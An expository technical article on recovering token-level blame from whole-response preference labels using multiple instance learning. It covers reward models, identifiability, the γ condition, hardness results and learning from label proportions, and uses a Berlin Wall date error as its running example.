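# Recovering token-level blame from whole-response preference labels with multiple instance learning

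## Tokens, responses, preference labels and bags

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. People who want to improve such a model usually judge whole responses, either by marking an answer right or wrong or by picking the better of two. Training then raises or lowers the probability of individual tokens, so the training method has to divide the blame for a bad response among its tokens. Multiple instance learning is the branch of machine learning that studies this kind of inference, in which only collections are labeled, not their members. For text, the question is when labels on whole responses are enough to identify which parts were at fault.

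Suppose a model writes two responses to the prompt "When did the Berlin Wall fall?" Response A is "The Berlin Wall fell on 9 November 1989, hours after a muddled press conference." Response B is "The Wall came down on 9 November 1987. Crowds crossed into West Berlin that same night." B contains one false date. A labeller reads both and marks B as worse. That mark is a preference label, and the two responses with their label make up a preference pair.

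Anyone who knows the history can see what is wrong with B, but the record contains only a prompt, two responses and one bit recording which response the labeller preferred. The labeller may have objected to the year, but the bit would be the same if they disliked "the Wall" in place of "the Berlin Wall", found the second sentence irrelevant, or wanted a mention of the press conference. The record doesn't even show that B has a fault, because a labeller choosing between two good answers must still mark one as worse.

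Suppose the tokenizer splits B into 19 tokens, one for each word and full stop and two for the year, "198" and "7". The correct year also starts with "198", so the only wrong token is the ninth, "7".

### From preferences to rewards

The usual next step is to fit a reward model, which Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes as a language model with a small extra layer that turns its internal state at the end of a response into one number, R. The link between that number and the labels is the Bradley–Terry formula:

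P(A beats B) = σ(R(A) − R(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ maps any number to a probability between 0 and 1. If R(A) = 2.0 and R(B) = 0.5, the gap is 1.5 and A should win about 82% of comparisons. The formula uses only these two whole-response scores and has no term for individual tokens. Training adjusts the model to make the observed choices likely, with a penalty of −log P for each pair, which here is 0.20 if the labeller chose A and 1.70 if the labeller chose B. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, calls this logistic regression on reward differences and cautions that the score stands for whatever the labeller was responding to in the sampled responses.

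A sparse reward arrives once, at the end of the response, while a dense reward gives a number to every token, sentence or step. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows how a sparse reward works in REINFORCE, one of the oldest training rules. The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, and REINFORCE multiplies that sum by R minus a baseline, so every token gets the same multiplier. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common descendant, uses the mean score of a group of responses to the same prompt as its baseline. If four responses score 2.0, 1.5, 1.0 and 0.5, the mean is 1.25 and the worst response gets a multiplier of −0.75. Many implementations also divide by the spread of the scores. If B is the worst response, training pushes down on "West" and "Berlin" with the same coefficient as on "7".

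This works better than it sounds, because over many responses the harmless tokens also appear in good answers. Zhang's (2026) survey of credit assignment, *From Reasoning to Agentic*, calls it a crude approximation that works for shorter texts. But responses have grown from roughly 500 tokens in early training from human preferences to an average of about 23,000 for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 on a 2025 mathematics competition, by Zhang's figures, and each still gets only one verdict at the end.

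Having a number at every token is not yet a solution. Lambert describes outcome reward models, which predict at each token whether the final answer will be correct, and whose training copies the label of the whole response onto all its tokens. If B counts as incorrect, "Berlin" gets the target 0 just as "7" does. (Step-level reward models, which score each step of a piece of reasoning, need labels for the steps or some way of inferring them.)

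### Bags and instances

Multiple instance learning came out of drug design. A molecule can take many shapes because some of its bonds rotate, and only one or a few of those shapes fit the binding site on a larger molecule. A laboratory test shows whether the molecule works, but not which shape fits. Dietterich, Lathrop and Lozano-Pérez (1997), in *Solving the multiple instance problem with axis-parallel rectangles*, compared this to the problem of a locksmith who wants to know what key opens a supply room. He cannot try the door, and the staff give him their key chains and tell him only that each chain has a key that works.

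They wrote the assumption down as a formula. Let g(x) = 1 if a shape x binds and 0 otherwise. Then a molecule with shapes x₁, …, xₙ has the label

f = 1 if g(xⱼ) = 1 for at least one j, and f = 0 otherwise.

This is now the standard assumption of the field. It has a useful asymmetry, because we know that every shape of an inactive molecule is inactive, but not which shape made an active molecule active.

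Dietterich and colleagues tested the idea on molecules that human judges had sorted into musks and non-musks. One data set had 92 molecules with 476 shapes in total, and the other had 102 molecules with 6,598 shapes. The second set was harder to learn from, which the researchers attributed to its larger number of shapes per molecule. Algorithms that ignored the multiple instance problem did very poorly, while the best algorithm that tried to identify the responsible shapes classified 89% of molecules correctly. Its choice of shapes could not be checked, because nobody had measured the activity of individual shapes.

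Maron and Lozano-Pérez (1997) call a labelled collection a bag and each of its members an instance. For text, the bag is the response, but the instances can be chosen in different ways. Makhija, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *FRACTAL*, use sentences. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026), on mathematical reasoning, uses prefixes, each made up of the prompt and the response up to some point. Here, "positive" means containing a fault and "negative" means free of faults, because one false date can make a response false even if everything else in it is true.

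The choice of instance changes the number of positives. With tokens as instances, B has 19 instances, one of which is positive. With sentences, it has two instances, one of which is positive. With prefixes, it has 19 instances, and 11 are positive because every prefix ending at "7" or later contains the error.

The analogy with molecules is imperfect because the tokens in a bag are parts of one response, while the shapes in a bag are alternative versions of one molecule. *Multiple Instance Learning* (Carbonneau, Cheplygina and colleagues, 2016), a survey of the field, repeats this distinction between two kinds of bag. A shape binds or fails to bind on its own, whereas "7" is false only after "9 November 198" and in answer to this question. The "at least one" rule is close to a description of the chemistry for molecules, but for text it is an assumption about how the judge works, and it is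 sometimes wrong.

A preference label also gives less information than the molecule's label did, because it compares two bags and doesn't show whether either is positive. An outcome label, such as "incorrect", is closer to the molecule's label.

### Four things that go by the name of token blame

Zhang warns against combining predictive value, plausibility and causal contribution into a single unspecified quantity called credit. The same warning applies to "blame", which can refer to at least four different quantities.

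The plainest kind of blame is error, where the token itself is wrong. A historian can judge this from the text, without knowing anything about the labeller or the model. In B, "7" is the only wrong token out of 19.

Blame can also mean the amount a token contributed to the judge's score. If the labeller does not know the year, "7" contributed nothing, and B lost because it leaves out the press conference, an omission that cannot be assigned to any token. A labeller who does know the year might take off a full point for the error, and the remaining half point of the 1.5 gap would come from somewhere else. The amounts also depend on the judge's rule, so if the judge rejects any response that contains an error, a second false date does not change the score.

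A token's effect on what follows is a different quantity. Each token narrows what the model will write next. In a made-up example, a checker accepts or rejects the finished response. After "The Wall came down", the model goes on to an acceptable answer 90% of the time, often by giving just the year. After "on", which commits it to a full date, the figure is 80%, and it stays there through "198". After "7", it is 5%, because the model seldom corrects itself. By this measure, "7" lowers the chance of an acceptable answer by 75 percentage points and "on" lowers it by 10, even though "on" is not an error.

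Zhang defines this effect as the expected result with the actual token minus the expected result with a replacement, starting from the same state and following the same procedure afterwards. The number is meaningful only once the state, the replacement and the procedure are specified. In the example, the replacement is whatever the model would otherwise have written. A stronger model might finish the response and repair the slip 60% of the time. If the chance of success before the slip stays at 80%, the loss from "7" then falls from 75 points to 20, although the text of B is unchanged.

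Finally, one can analyze a fitted model to attribute a share of its score to each token. *Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) computes how a frozen reward model's score would respond to a small change in each token's input, and uses this to estimate whether making the written token more probable would raise or lower the reward. It then redistributes GRPO's uniform coefficient within the response, keeping its sign and average, so that the largest share goes to the tokens where the update is expected to increase the reward most.

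Such an attribution describes the reward model. If that model has learned to penalize short answers, or the word "Crowds", the attribution will assign the blame to those features, and "7" may get none of it. Zhang treats the outputs of learned judges and step-level reward models as proxies until someone calibrates them against actual interventions or continuations. A reward model's gradient seems to call for the same caution.

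### What it means for labels to determine blame

Whether response labels can determine any of these quantities is a question of identifiability. Basse and Bojinov (2020) give the usual definition in *A general theory of identification*: a parameter θ of a statistical model is identifiable if different values of θ always produce different distributions of the data. Here θ would be the tokens' scores or labels, and the data would be prompts, responses and judgments.

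Preference labels can identify the difference between two responses' reward scores, but not the scores themselves. For example, scores of 2.0 and 0.5 give A an 82% chance of winning, and so do scores of 12.0 and 10.5. Token scores can also be unidentifiable. Suppose a response's score is the sum of its tokens' scores, and "West" and "Berlin" only ever occur together. Then scores of −1 and 0, 0 and −1, or −0.5 each all predict the same labels, because only the pair's total affects the response's score.

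Having too little data is a separate problem from a lack of identification. Taber (2018) defines identification only for the population and ignores sampling, in the lecture notes *Identification*. If ten labellers compare A with B and eight prefer A, a 95% confidence interval for the gap in scores runs from about −0.2 to 3.7. If 818 of 1,000 prefer A, it runs from about 1.35 to 1.67. More labellers would narrow the interval further, but even a billion would not help to choose between 2.0 and 12.0 for R(A).

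Poor optimisation is a separate problem from non-identifiability. Even when there are plenty of labels and they determine the scores, a training run can stop at a poor fit, which a longer run or a better optimiser fixes. In practice, non-identifiability, too little data and poor optimisation are easy to confuse, because each can leave two training runs with different token scores. If one run fits the labels worse than the other, poor optimisation is the natural explanation. If both fit a very large data set equally well, the natural explanation is non-identifiability.

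Zhang gives a small example in which logs of texts and outcomes don't determine even the sign of a token's effect. The model writes one token when a hidden coin lands heads and another when it lands tails, and the outcome is always good. In one world, the heads token would work on either side of the coin, while the tails token works only on tails. In another, the tails token would work on either side, while the heads token works only on heads. The average effect of writing the heads token instead of the tails token is +1/2 in the first world and −1/2 in the second, but both worlds produce identical logs.

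### Right about the bag, wrong about the instance

A model trained on response labels can predict them well on new responses and still be wrong about individual tokens. Carbonneau and colleagues illustrate this with two decision boundaries that both classify every bag correctly, though only one also classifies every instance correctly. In the studies they review, the best method for classifying bags is rarely the best for classifying instances.

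A model can score well on tokens and badly on responses, or the reverse. For example, if every response has 100 tokens and no faults, a model that wrongly flags one token in each response labels 99% of the tokens correctly but, under the "at least one" rule, gets every response wrong.

The reverse case, in which a model labels responses correctly but blames the wrong tokens, is a more serious problem for assigning blame. Suppose that, in some collection of history answers, every faulty response happens to contain the word "Crowds" and no fault-free response does. A model that flags only "Crowds" labels every response correctly, but in B it flags a harmless word and misses the false date. New responses from the same source won't reveal the mistake, because the coincidence holds there too. An assumption about the data can rule this out. For example, the γ condition requires every faultless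 instance to also appear in faultless bags with at least some minimum probability.

Suppose a model flags a response exactly when it flags at least one of its tokens. If it classifies every response correctly, it flags no tokens in the fault-free responses. Any token-level errors it makes are therefore in the faulty responses, which are the only ones where we need to identify the tokens at fault.

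## When one faulty part makes the whole response faulty

The easiest judge to analyse rejects a response if any part of it is faulty and accepts it otherwise. Write y(x) = 1 if an instance x is faulty and y(x) = 0 if it is harmless. The label of a response B is then

y(B) = max y(x), taken over all instances x in B.

This is the standard assumption from drug design, written as a maximum.

As in the molecule tests, an accepted response shows that every token in it is fine, but a rejected one shows only that at least one token is faulty. If the judge rejects a response of 19 tokens, 2^19 − 1 = 524,287 ways of labeling the tokens are consistent with the rejection. The faulty token has to be found by elimination. If all but one of the tokens in a rejected response have appeared in accepted responses, the remaining token is the faulty one.

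Elimination doesn't work without accepted responses. Sabato and Tishby (2011), in *Multi-Instance Learning with Any Hypothesis Class*, give the extreme case, where every bag contains both a positive and a negative instance. The judge rejects everything, and no number of labels will separate the two kinds. (Preference data has a similar gap, because the winner of a comparison may be faulty too.)

Elimination also requires that an instance be always faulty or always harmless. The token "7" alone doesn't meet this requirement, because an accepted response about 1997 would clear it even in responses where it is wrong. For now, an instance is a token plus enough context to determine whether it is right.

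### If tokens were independent

*A Note on Learning from Multiple-Instance Examples* (Blum and Kalai, 1998) gave the first general answer. It showed that the learner hardly needs the bags when all instances in all bags are independent draws from one distribution.

Take a response of r tokens, keep one token at random, throw away the rest, and give the kept token the response's label. If the token is faulty, the judge must have rejected the response, so the token's label is right. If the token is harmless, its label is right only when the other r − 1 tokens are harmless too. Suppose each token is harmless with probability q. By independence,

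γ = P(judge accepts the response, given that this token is harmless) = q^(r−1).

Repeating this over many responses gives an ordinary set of labelled tokens, except that each harmless token has the same probability, 1 − γ, of being mislabelled, while faulty tokens are always labelled correctly. Learning theorists call this kind of error one-sided random classification noise.

Blum and Kalai proved that any class of rules learnable under this noise is also learnable from independent bags. "Learnable" here means probably approximately correct (PAC) learnable, meaning that for any error target ε and failure probability δ, the algorithm returns a rule with error below ε with probability at least 1 − δ.

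Papers disagree about how widely one-sided noise can be handled. Diochnos, Sloan and Turán (2012), in *On multiple-instance learning of halfspaces*, say that every class known to be efficiently learnable from clean labels is also known to be learnable with one-sided random noise, although nobody has proved that this must always hold. Goel and Klivans (2017), in *Learning Neural Networks with Two Nonlinear Layers in Polynomial Time*, write that algorithms for one-sided noise are lacking even for simple classes. They may differ because Goel and Klivans are also considering Sabato and Tishby's work, which allows dependent instances and so has to handle less regular noise.

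γ falls quickly as responses get longer. If one token in a hundred is faulty, q is 0.99, and γ is about 0.135 for a response of 200 tokens and 0.007 for one of 500. Grouping the 200 tokens into ten sentences of 20 tokens raises γ only to about 0.16, because each sentence is harmless with probability 0.99^20, or about 0.818, and the other nine are all harmless with probability 0.818^9.

This is because q^r is the share of responses the judge accepts, and γ is that share divided by q. Switching from tokens to sentences changes q from 0.99 to 0.818, but the judge still accepts only 13.4% of the responses. To keep γ at 0.1 in a response of 23,000 tokens, the average length Zhang gives for DeepSeek-R1 on competition mathematics, the model could produce only about one faulty token in 10,000.

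When γ is tiny, verdicts are easy to predict even though faults are hard to find. At 500 tokens the judge accepts fewer than 1% of responses, so a rule that flags every token gets 99.3% of the verdicts right while mislabelling 99% of the tokens. *On Learning from Ambiguous Information* (Auer, 1998) gives an algorithm for learning "rectangles", rules that flag an instance when each of its features lies within some range. When the share of negative bags in the sample is small enough, the algorithm outputs the rule that calls everything positive. The guarantee still holds, because Auer measures error on bags. *PAC Learning Axis-Aligned Rectangles with Respect to Product Distributions from Multiple-Instance Examples* (Long and Tan, 1998) also measures error on bags, and its theorem requires the features of each instance to be independent of one another. Anyone who wants token blame has to check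 whether a theorem bounds error on bags or on instances.

Tokens in text are not independent, since each depends on the ones before it, but the effect of this dependence on γ is less obvious. Suppose again that 1% of tokens are faulty and responses have 200 tokens, for an average of two faults per response. If faults come in clusters of ten, only a fifth of responses contain any, and the average harmless token is in an accepted response about 80% of the time instead of 13.5%. Dependence can therefore help a lot on average. But harmless tokens no longer all have the same chance of being in an accepted response, and some may appear only alongside faults.

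### The γ condition

In *Learning Instance Concepts from Multiple-Instance Data with Bags as Distributions* (2014), Doran and Ray replaced the independence assumption with a requirement aimed at those unlucky tokens. They developed it further in *Multiple-Instance Learning from Distributions* (2016).

They treat a bag as a probability distribution over instances. The idea comes from chemistry, where a molecule moves continuously between shapes and spends more time in some than in others, so any list of its shapes is only a sample. A response is simpler because all its tokens are known, and one can give each of them equal weight. To generate data, one draws a bag and then draws an instance from it. Different bags can have very different contents, and the instances within a bag can depend on each other.

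For each instance x, define

c(x) = P(the bag is positive, given that x came from it).

For text, this is the share of x's occurrences that fall in rejected responses. Doran and Ray then make two assumptions:

- If x is faulty, c(x) = 1. A fault never occurs in an accepted response.
- If x is harmless, c(x) ≤ 1 − γ, for some γ > 0 that is the same for all harmless instances.

The second line is the γ condition. Blum and Kalai's setting is the special case where every harmless instance has c(x) = 1 − q^(r−1).

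With unlimited data, the labels determine c(x) for every instance that occurs, which identifies the faulty instances as exactly those with c(x) = 1. This only requires c(x) to be below 1 for each harmless instance. The common floor γ matters when data are finite, because without it some harmless instances could be cleared so rarely that no fixed number of labels would be enough.

Doran and Ray explain the condition with forks and spoons. Someone wants to teach a program what a spoon is, using photographs labelled "spoon" or "no spoon". But every photograph with a spoon also has a fork in it, and no fork appears without a spoon. The labels are therefore equally consistent with the target being the spoon or the fork. A single photograph of a fork without a spoon, labelled "no spoon", would rule out the fork as the target.

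The same problem can arise in text. Suppose a model often invents statistics, always introduces them with the harmless phrase "It is worth noting that", and never uses the phrase elsewhere. The judge rejects every response that contains the phrase, so c = 1 for both the phrase and the fabricated claim. As with "Crowds" in the history answers, a rule that blames only the harmless words predicts every verdict correctly, and more responses from the same model won't reveal the mistake.

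Now suppose the phrase occurs in 220 responses, of which 200 contain the fabrication and the other 20 are fine and accepted by the judge. Then c = 200/220 for the phrase, and γ can be as large as 1/11. The labels now determine the answer, though a small sample can still be misleading. After 10 occurrences, the chance that the phrase has never appeared in an accepted response is (10/11)^10, or about 39%. After 50, it is under 1%.

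The two assumptions put lopsided demands on the judge. A judge who sometimes rejects a fault-free response does little harm. In the Berlin Wall example, a labeller might reject an answer for leaving out the press conference, which no token can be blamed for. Doran and Ray note that their theorems about instances allow positive bags with no positive instance in them, as long as every harmless instance still reaches negative bags at rate γ. (Their theorems about the labels of the underlying bags need a further assumption, that positive instances make up at least some minimum fraction of each positive bag.)

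A judge who misses faults is more dangerous. If the judge misses the fabricated statistic in 10 of the 200 responses that contain it, the elimination rule wrongly clears the statistic, because it treats anything that appears in an accepted response as faultless. The fabrication still looks worse than the phrase when we compare rejection rates, since the judge rejects 95% of the responses with the fabrication and 86% of those with the phrase. But the theorems don't cover this case, because they assume that the judge never misses a fault.

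### How many labels it takes

Doran and Ray prove one theorem about labelling instances and another about ranking them. In both, an example is one instance drawn from one bag and given that bag's label.

The labelling theorem applies to any class of rules with a finite VC dimension d, a standard measure of how flexible a class is. If the true rule belongs to the class and the γ condition holds, then a number of examples of order

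(1/(εγ)) · (d · log(1/(εγ)) + log(1/δ))

is enough to find, with probability at least 1 − δ, a rule that mislabels less than a fraction ε of instances. The method is a cautious form of elimination. Among the rules that flag nothing from any negative bag, pick the one that flags as many instances from positive bags as possible. The proof borrows a result by Hans Ulrich Simon on one-sided noise whose rate varies from instance to instance but stays below some limit under 1. Here the limit is 1 − γ.

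In the independent example with q = 0.99, going from 200 to 500 tokens cuts γ by a factor of 20. At ε = 0.05, this raises the term containing d by a factor of about 33. But ε = 0.05 is useless in that example because only 1% of the tokens are faulty, so a rule that never flags anything already has an error of 0.01. Learning anything about faults requires an ε well below the share of faulty tokens, which increases the number of labels needed.

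The theorem bounds the number of examples needed but not the computing time. Finding the best cautious rule is NP-hard for some classes, which means nobody knows a fast method that always works.

The ranking theorem gets around this with a weaker measure of success, AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen faulty instance gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. It holds for the most naive method, which copies each bag's label onto its instances and then fits a model to predict the copied label.

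This works because the model estimates c(x). A faulty instance has c(x) = 1 and a harmless one has c(x) of at most 1 − γ, so their values differ by at least γ. If every estimate is within γ/2 of c(x), no harmless instance can score above a faulty one.

A model can rank tokens perfectly and still misclassify them. In the independent example with 200 tokens, a perfectly fitted model gives faulty tokens a rejection probability of 1 and harmless tokens 0.865, so a cut-off of 0.5 flags every token. A cut-off of 0.93 would classify them correctly, but choosing it requires the value of γ, which the learner doesn't have. The outcome reward models that Lambert describes are also trained with the response's label copied onto every token, so using them to classify tokens risks the same mistake. They are harder to analyse, though, because their predictions depend on the preceding text as well.

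The price of this simplicity is a much worse bound. The number of examples is of order

(1/(εγp)^4) · (D · log(1/(εγp)) + log(1/δ)),

where p is the share of the rarer kind of instance and D is the pseudo-dimension, the counterpart of VC dimension for rules that output a number. With p = 0.01, γ = 0.135 and ε = 0.05, the first factor alone is about 5 × 10^16. This is an upper limit that covers the worst case, so it proves that ranking is possible without being much of a guide to how many labels a real project needs.

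Doran and Ray checked the practical side with artificial data. They drew points in a plane from two overlapping clouds, with a straight line as the true boundary, and flipped the labels of negative points with a probability set by γ. For each γ they searched for the smallest training set on which a linear support vector machine, a standard classifier, reached an AUC of 0.95 in at least half of 100 trials. The required size rose steadily as γ shrank, and it rose more slowly when only some negative points suffered the maximum noise. On a plot with both axes logarithmic the worst case was close to a straight line, which means the size grew as a power of 1/γ. (The paper calls the growth polylogarithmic, which would be much slower and doesn't fit a straight line on that plot.)

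The same classifiers were poor at labelling. At γ = 0.1 with constant noise, their accuracy never exceeded 50.2%, however large the training set. Nine in ten negative points had a positive label, so a classifier fitted to those labels would call nearly everything positive and be right about half the time.

The 2014 experiments found a similar pattern on real data. They used 12 data sets of photographs in which different objects appear against the same set of backgrounds, so a background in a positive picture is likely to appear in a negative one too. Copying labels did badly on accuracy compared with four support vector methods designed for bags, but matched the best of them on AUC.

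The 2016 study extended the comparison to 55 data sets of molecules, images, text and birdsong. Of these, 45 had labels for individual instances, which Doran and Ray used only for scoring. Copying labels ranked first of the five methods at ordering instances, averaged over those 45 data sets. It was statistically indistinguishable from the best methods at ordering bags across all 55.

The averages hide some bad failures on text, the kind of data that matters here. Copying labels gave the best instance ranking on ten of the 20 text data sets, which were made from newsgroup posts. But on six others its AUC was below 0.75, while at least one specialised method scored above 0.91 each time. Its worst score was 0.454, slightly worse than guessing, when the best alternative scored 0.940. Too little data could explain these failures, as could poor settings, since the researchers had to tune every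 method on bag labels.

Doran and Ray interpret the overall results as evidence that the γ condition often holds in practice. The evidence is indirect, because they measured rankings rather than γ, and it comes from data sets far smaller and tidier than the output of a language model.

### When instances depend on each other

Sabato and Tishby drop the γ condition. Their guarantees allow any distribution over bags, with any dependence between the instances, and hold for rules other than "at least one", provided the learner knows the rule in advance. In exchange, they guarantee correct labels only for new bags, and they state explicitly that they do not try to classify single instances.

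Their central result bounds how flexible the rules for bags can be. If the rules for instances have VC dimension d and bags have at most r instances, the resulting rules for bags have VC dimension at most

max(16, 2d · log₂(2er)), where e ≈ 2.718.

For d = 10, this is about 202 at 200 tokens and 228 at 500. The number of labels needed to predict verdicts depends on this figure, so the extra 300 tokens require only slightly more labels. In the independent example, the same change in length reduced γ by a factor of 20.

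The fork-and-spoon case shows why predicting verdicts is much easier than assigning blame. A learner that blames the fork still labels every photograph correctly, so it succeeds by Sabato and Tishby's standard.

Accuracy does carry over in the other direction, at a steep exchange rate. Doran and Ray prove that if a rule mislabels a fraction ε of instances, and one flags a bag whenever the rule flags something in it, the error on bags is at most the bag size times ε. To guarantee 5% error on responses of 200 tokens this way, the rule may mislabel only one token in 4,000. (The bound compares the rule with the true contents of each bag, so a judge who rejects clean responses adds further error.)

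Dependence also makes learning slow. The best-known result is in *Approximating Hyper-Rectangles* (Auer, Long and Srinivasan, 2000; first presented in 1997). As Auer states it, if an algorithm could learn rectangles from bags with an arbitrary distribution, in time polynomial in the number of features, the bag size, 1/ε and 1/δ, then RP = NP. That would mean fast randomised algorithms exist for a large family of problems that computer scientists believe have none.

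This theorem concerns computing time and applies to algorithms that must return a rectangle. Sabato and Tishby describe a weaker barrier for algorithms that may return any kind of rule, since success would also solve a long-open problem about learning logical formulas. Neither result rules out fast learning for other classes, or for rectangles when the bags are well behaved.

The difficulty comes from how the proof constructs its bags. It starts from a logical formula made of several clauses, which is true if at least one clause is true. Each setting of the variables becomes a bag, and each clause under that setting becomes an instance. Suppose some setting makes the first clause true and the second false. The instance for the second clause is negative, but it appears only in this one bag, alongside a positive instance, so no negative bag can show that it is negative. This means that γ =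 0, as Doran and Ray point out.

Diochnos and colleagues have a second hardness result with the same feature. It concerns halfspaces, which are rules that flag an instance when a weighted sum of its features reaches a threshold. They prove that deciding whether any halfspace fits a given set of labelled bags is NP-complete for every fixed bag size of three or more. Their proof turns a logic puzzle into bags, with a positive bag for each constraint and an instance for each way of satisfying it. The only negative bag contains just the origin, so it doesn't identify any instance in the positive bags as negative. When instances are independent, Blum and Kalai's method still learns halfspaces efficiently, because it only has to handle bags that arise at random, not the worst possible set.

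Doran and Ray conjecture from such cases that γ = 0 generally causes the hardness. The guess is reasonable, but a positive γ does not guarantee speed, since their own cautious method can be NP-hard.

Goel and Klivans handle dependent instances by assuming a different labeling rule. In their model, the probability of a positive label is a smooth, increasing and known function of the instances' average score. For some simple scoring rules, they can then learn to predict the labels of new bags in polynomial time. Their guarantee again covers only bag labels, not the labels of individual instances, and averaging does not match a judge who rejects a response over a single fault.

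The pattern in the hardness proofs, a harmless instance that appears only alongside a fault, is very common in text. The answer that dates the fall of the Wall to "9 November 1987" continues "Crowds crossed into West Berlin". The token "Crowds" is harmless, but if an instance consists of a token and all the text before it, every response that contains this instance also contains the false year. The judge rejects them all, so c = 1 and the γ condition fails. This happens for every harmless token after the first fault in any response. Including less context brings back the earlier problem, where accepted responses about other dates make the "7" look harmless.

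The γ condition is sufficient for finding faults but not always necessary, because restricting the class of rules can also work. If every rule in the class must treat "Crowds" the same way after a wrong year as after a right one, then accepted answers that mention crowds show that the word is not a fault anywhere. Large neural networks can represent both rules that make this distinction and rules that don't, so the details of training, not the labels, determine which kind the network learns.

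Another solution is to use prefixes as instances. Every prefix that includes the false year then counts as faulty by definition, so it is no longer necessary to show that "Crowds" is not at fault. However, even perfect prefix labels would show only where the first fault occurs, so they would miss a second false date later in the answer.

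## When the judgment reflects a count, an average or the context

Most of the results so far assume a judge who rejects a response over a single fault, such as one dangerous instruction. But a judge may let one "perhaps" pass and object to six, or may dislike the overall tone. *A review of multi-instance learning assumptions* (Foulds and Frank, 2010) collects the other rules that researchers have used, often without stating them.

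Write N_c(B) for the number of instances of kind c in a response B, n for the total number of instances, and g(x) for the probability that an instance x is positive by itself. The main rules are:

| Rule | Formula | A judgment it might describe |
|---|---|---|
| At least one | N_c(B) ≥ 1 | Reject if there is one dangerous instruction |
| Several together | N_c(B) ≥ 1 for every c in some set | Reject if the response gives both a private person's name and their address |
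| Threshold | N_c(B) ≥ t_c for every c in the set | Reject if there are six or more hedges |
| Range | t_c ≤ N_c(B) ≤ z_c for every c in the set | Accept if there are between one and three hedges |
| Collective | P(positive) = (1/n) Σ g(x) | Reject more often the ruder the average sentence is |

Each of the first three rules is a special case of the one below it, in a hierarchy that Foulds and Frank take from Weidmann and colleagues (2003). They explain the hierarchy with keys and a locked door. The door may have several different locks, or several copies of the same lock that each use up a key, or a jailer may turn away anyone carrying too many keys. Carbonneau and colleagues give traffic jams as an example of a threshold, since it takes many cars to form one.

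The range formula in the table describes acceptance, while the others describe rejection. Swapping the two labels changes what a rule means, so anyone using a rule has to say which label it describes. The range rule also makes it hard to assign blame to individual words. The first "perhaps" makes an overconfident answer acceptable, but the fourth makes it unacceptable, so the effect of the word depends on how many times it has already appeared.

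Some judgments fall outside this hierarchy. A marking scheme might pass any answer that makes three of five listed points, and no set of counts with fixed limits can express that rule. In a weighted version of the collective rule, some instances count for more than others. With large weights on the faulty instances and tiny weights on the rest, it closely approximates the "at least one" rule.

### The same labels under three rules

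Suppose responses contain four kinds of token, a, b, c and d, and each kind is either always faulty or always harmless. The judge rejects "a b c c d" and accepts "d b c c d". Consider three rules the judge might be following:

- Max: reject if at least one token is faulty.
- Threshold: reject if at least two tokens are faulty.
- Mean: reject if at least half of the tokens are faulty, which for five tokens means three.

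The responses differ only in their first token, so under any of these rules "a" must be faulty and "d" harmless. Replacing "d" with "a" adds one fault and changes the verdict, so the shared tokens "b c c" must contain exactly one fault fewer than the number needed for rejection.

Under the max rule they contain no faults, so only a is faulty. Under the threshold rule they contain one fault, which must be b because c occurs twice. Under the mean rule they contain two, which must be the two c's. Each rule leaves only one of the 16 possible labellings, and it is different for each rule. A learner that assumes the wrong rule would fit both verdicts perfectly, find a unique answer and blame the wrong tokens.

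More responses can expose the mistake. For example, only the max rule's labelling predicts that the judge will reject "a d d". But this works only if a response on which the labellings disagree turns up, and real judges may not follow any of the three rules exactly. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2008) remark in *Multi-Instance Multi-Label Learning* that it is generally difficult to know which assumption best fits a real task. FRACTAL and other methods that use an aggregation rule still require choosing one.

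### When the label is an average

The judge could have revealed which tokens are faulty by reporting the share of faulty tokens instead of a verdict. Shares of 1/5 and 0 would mean that only a is faulty. Shares of 2/5 and 1/5 would mean that only a and b are faulty, and shares of 3/5 and 2/5 would mean that only a and c are faulty.

This is learning from label proportions, where the label of a bag is the mean of its instance labels:

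Y(B) = (1/n) Σ y(x), taken over all instances x in B.

Each label gives a linear equation in the unknown instance labels. If tokens have real-valued scores instead of a fault mark, the two responses give only two equations for four unknowns. With more responses, the equations have a unique solution as long as the mixtures of tokens vary enough. Tokens that always occur in the same proportions, like "West" and "Berlin" earlier, can't be separated by adding more responses.

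Work on learning from label proportions goes back at least to Quadrianto and colleagues (2009), who used the proportions to estimate the parameters of one family of models. *Learning from Label Proportions and Covariate-shifted Instances* (2024) also lists later theoretical work, including error bounds by Yu and colleagues (2014) and a method by Busa-Fekete and colleagues (2023) that derives substitute labels for the instances in random bags.

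Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2020) give a general result on averages in *Learning from Aggregate Observations*. (A different Zhang wrote the survey of credit assignment.) They assume that every instance has a hidden value, that the bag's label depends on the instances only through those values, and that the instances are independent. Their method finds the scoring function f that makes the observed bag labels most likely. For averages with normally distributed noise, this means minimising the squared gap between each bag's label and the mean of its predicted scores.

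They prove that this recovers the instance values, given unlimited data and some technical conditions. The central step is short. Suppose another function predicts every bag's average as well as the true one does, and let Δ(x) be the difference between the two functions at instance x. For bags of K instances,

0 = E[(Δ(x₁) + … + Δ(x_K))²] = K · E[Δ²] + K(K − 1) · (E[Δ])².

Neither term on the right can be negative, so both are zero, and the two functions agree on essentially every instance.

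Independence turns the cross terms into (E[Δ])². Without it, the errors on two words that always occur together can cancel in every bag. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their theory may not hold for dependent instances, but say that dependence can sometimes make bag labels more informative. For text, the theorem shows that averaging alone doesn't destroy the information, but the way words occur together can still destroy it.

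The method worked well when its assumptions held. Zhang and colleagues grouped instances from six standard data sets into bags of four and revealed only each bag's mean label. On the concrete data set, a model trained on these means had a mean squared error of 31.8 on individual instances, compared with 24.8 for a model trained on individual labels. Copying each bag's mean onto its four instances gave an error of 172. Copying labels often ranked instances well in Doran and Ray's experiments, but it recovered their values poorly here.

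### Values fixed only up to an equivalence

Other kinds of label don't fully determine a model's settings, even with unlimited data. Zhang and colleagues call two settings equivalent if they give the observed labels the same likelihood. More data moves the estimate towards the right group of equivalent settings, but can't identify the true setting within it.

Suppose each label says which of two single instances has the higher value. As with the scores of whole responses, adding a constant to every score changes nothing. With independent instances and normal noise of a fixed size, Zhang and colleagues prove that this constant is the only freedom left. Knowing the average value, or a few individual values, removes it. (A preference label compares two whole responses, not two instances, so this result doesn't carry over to token scores.)

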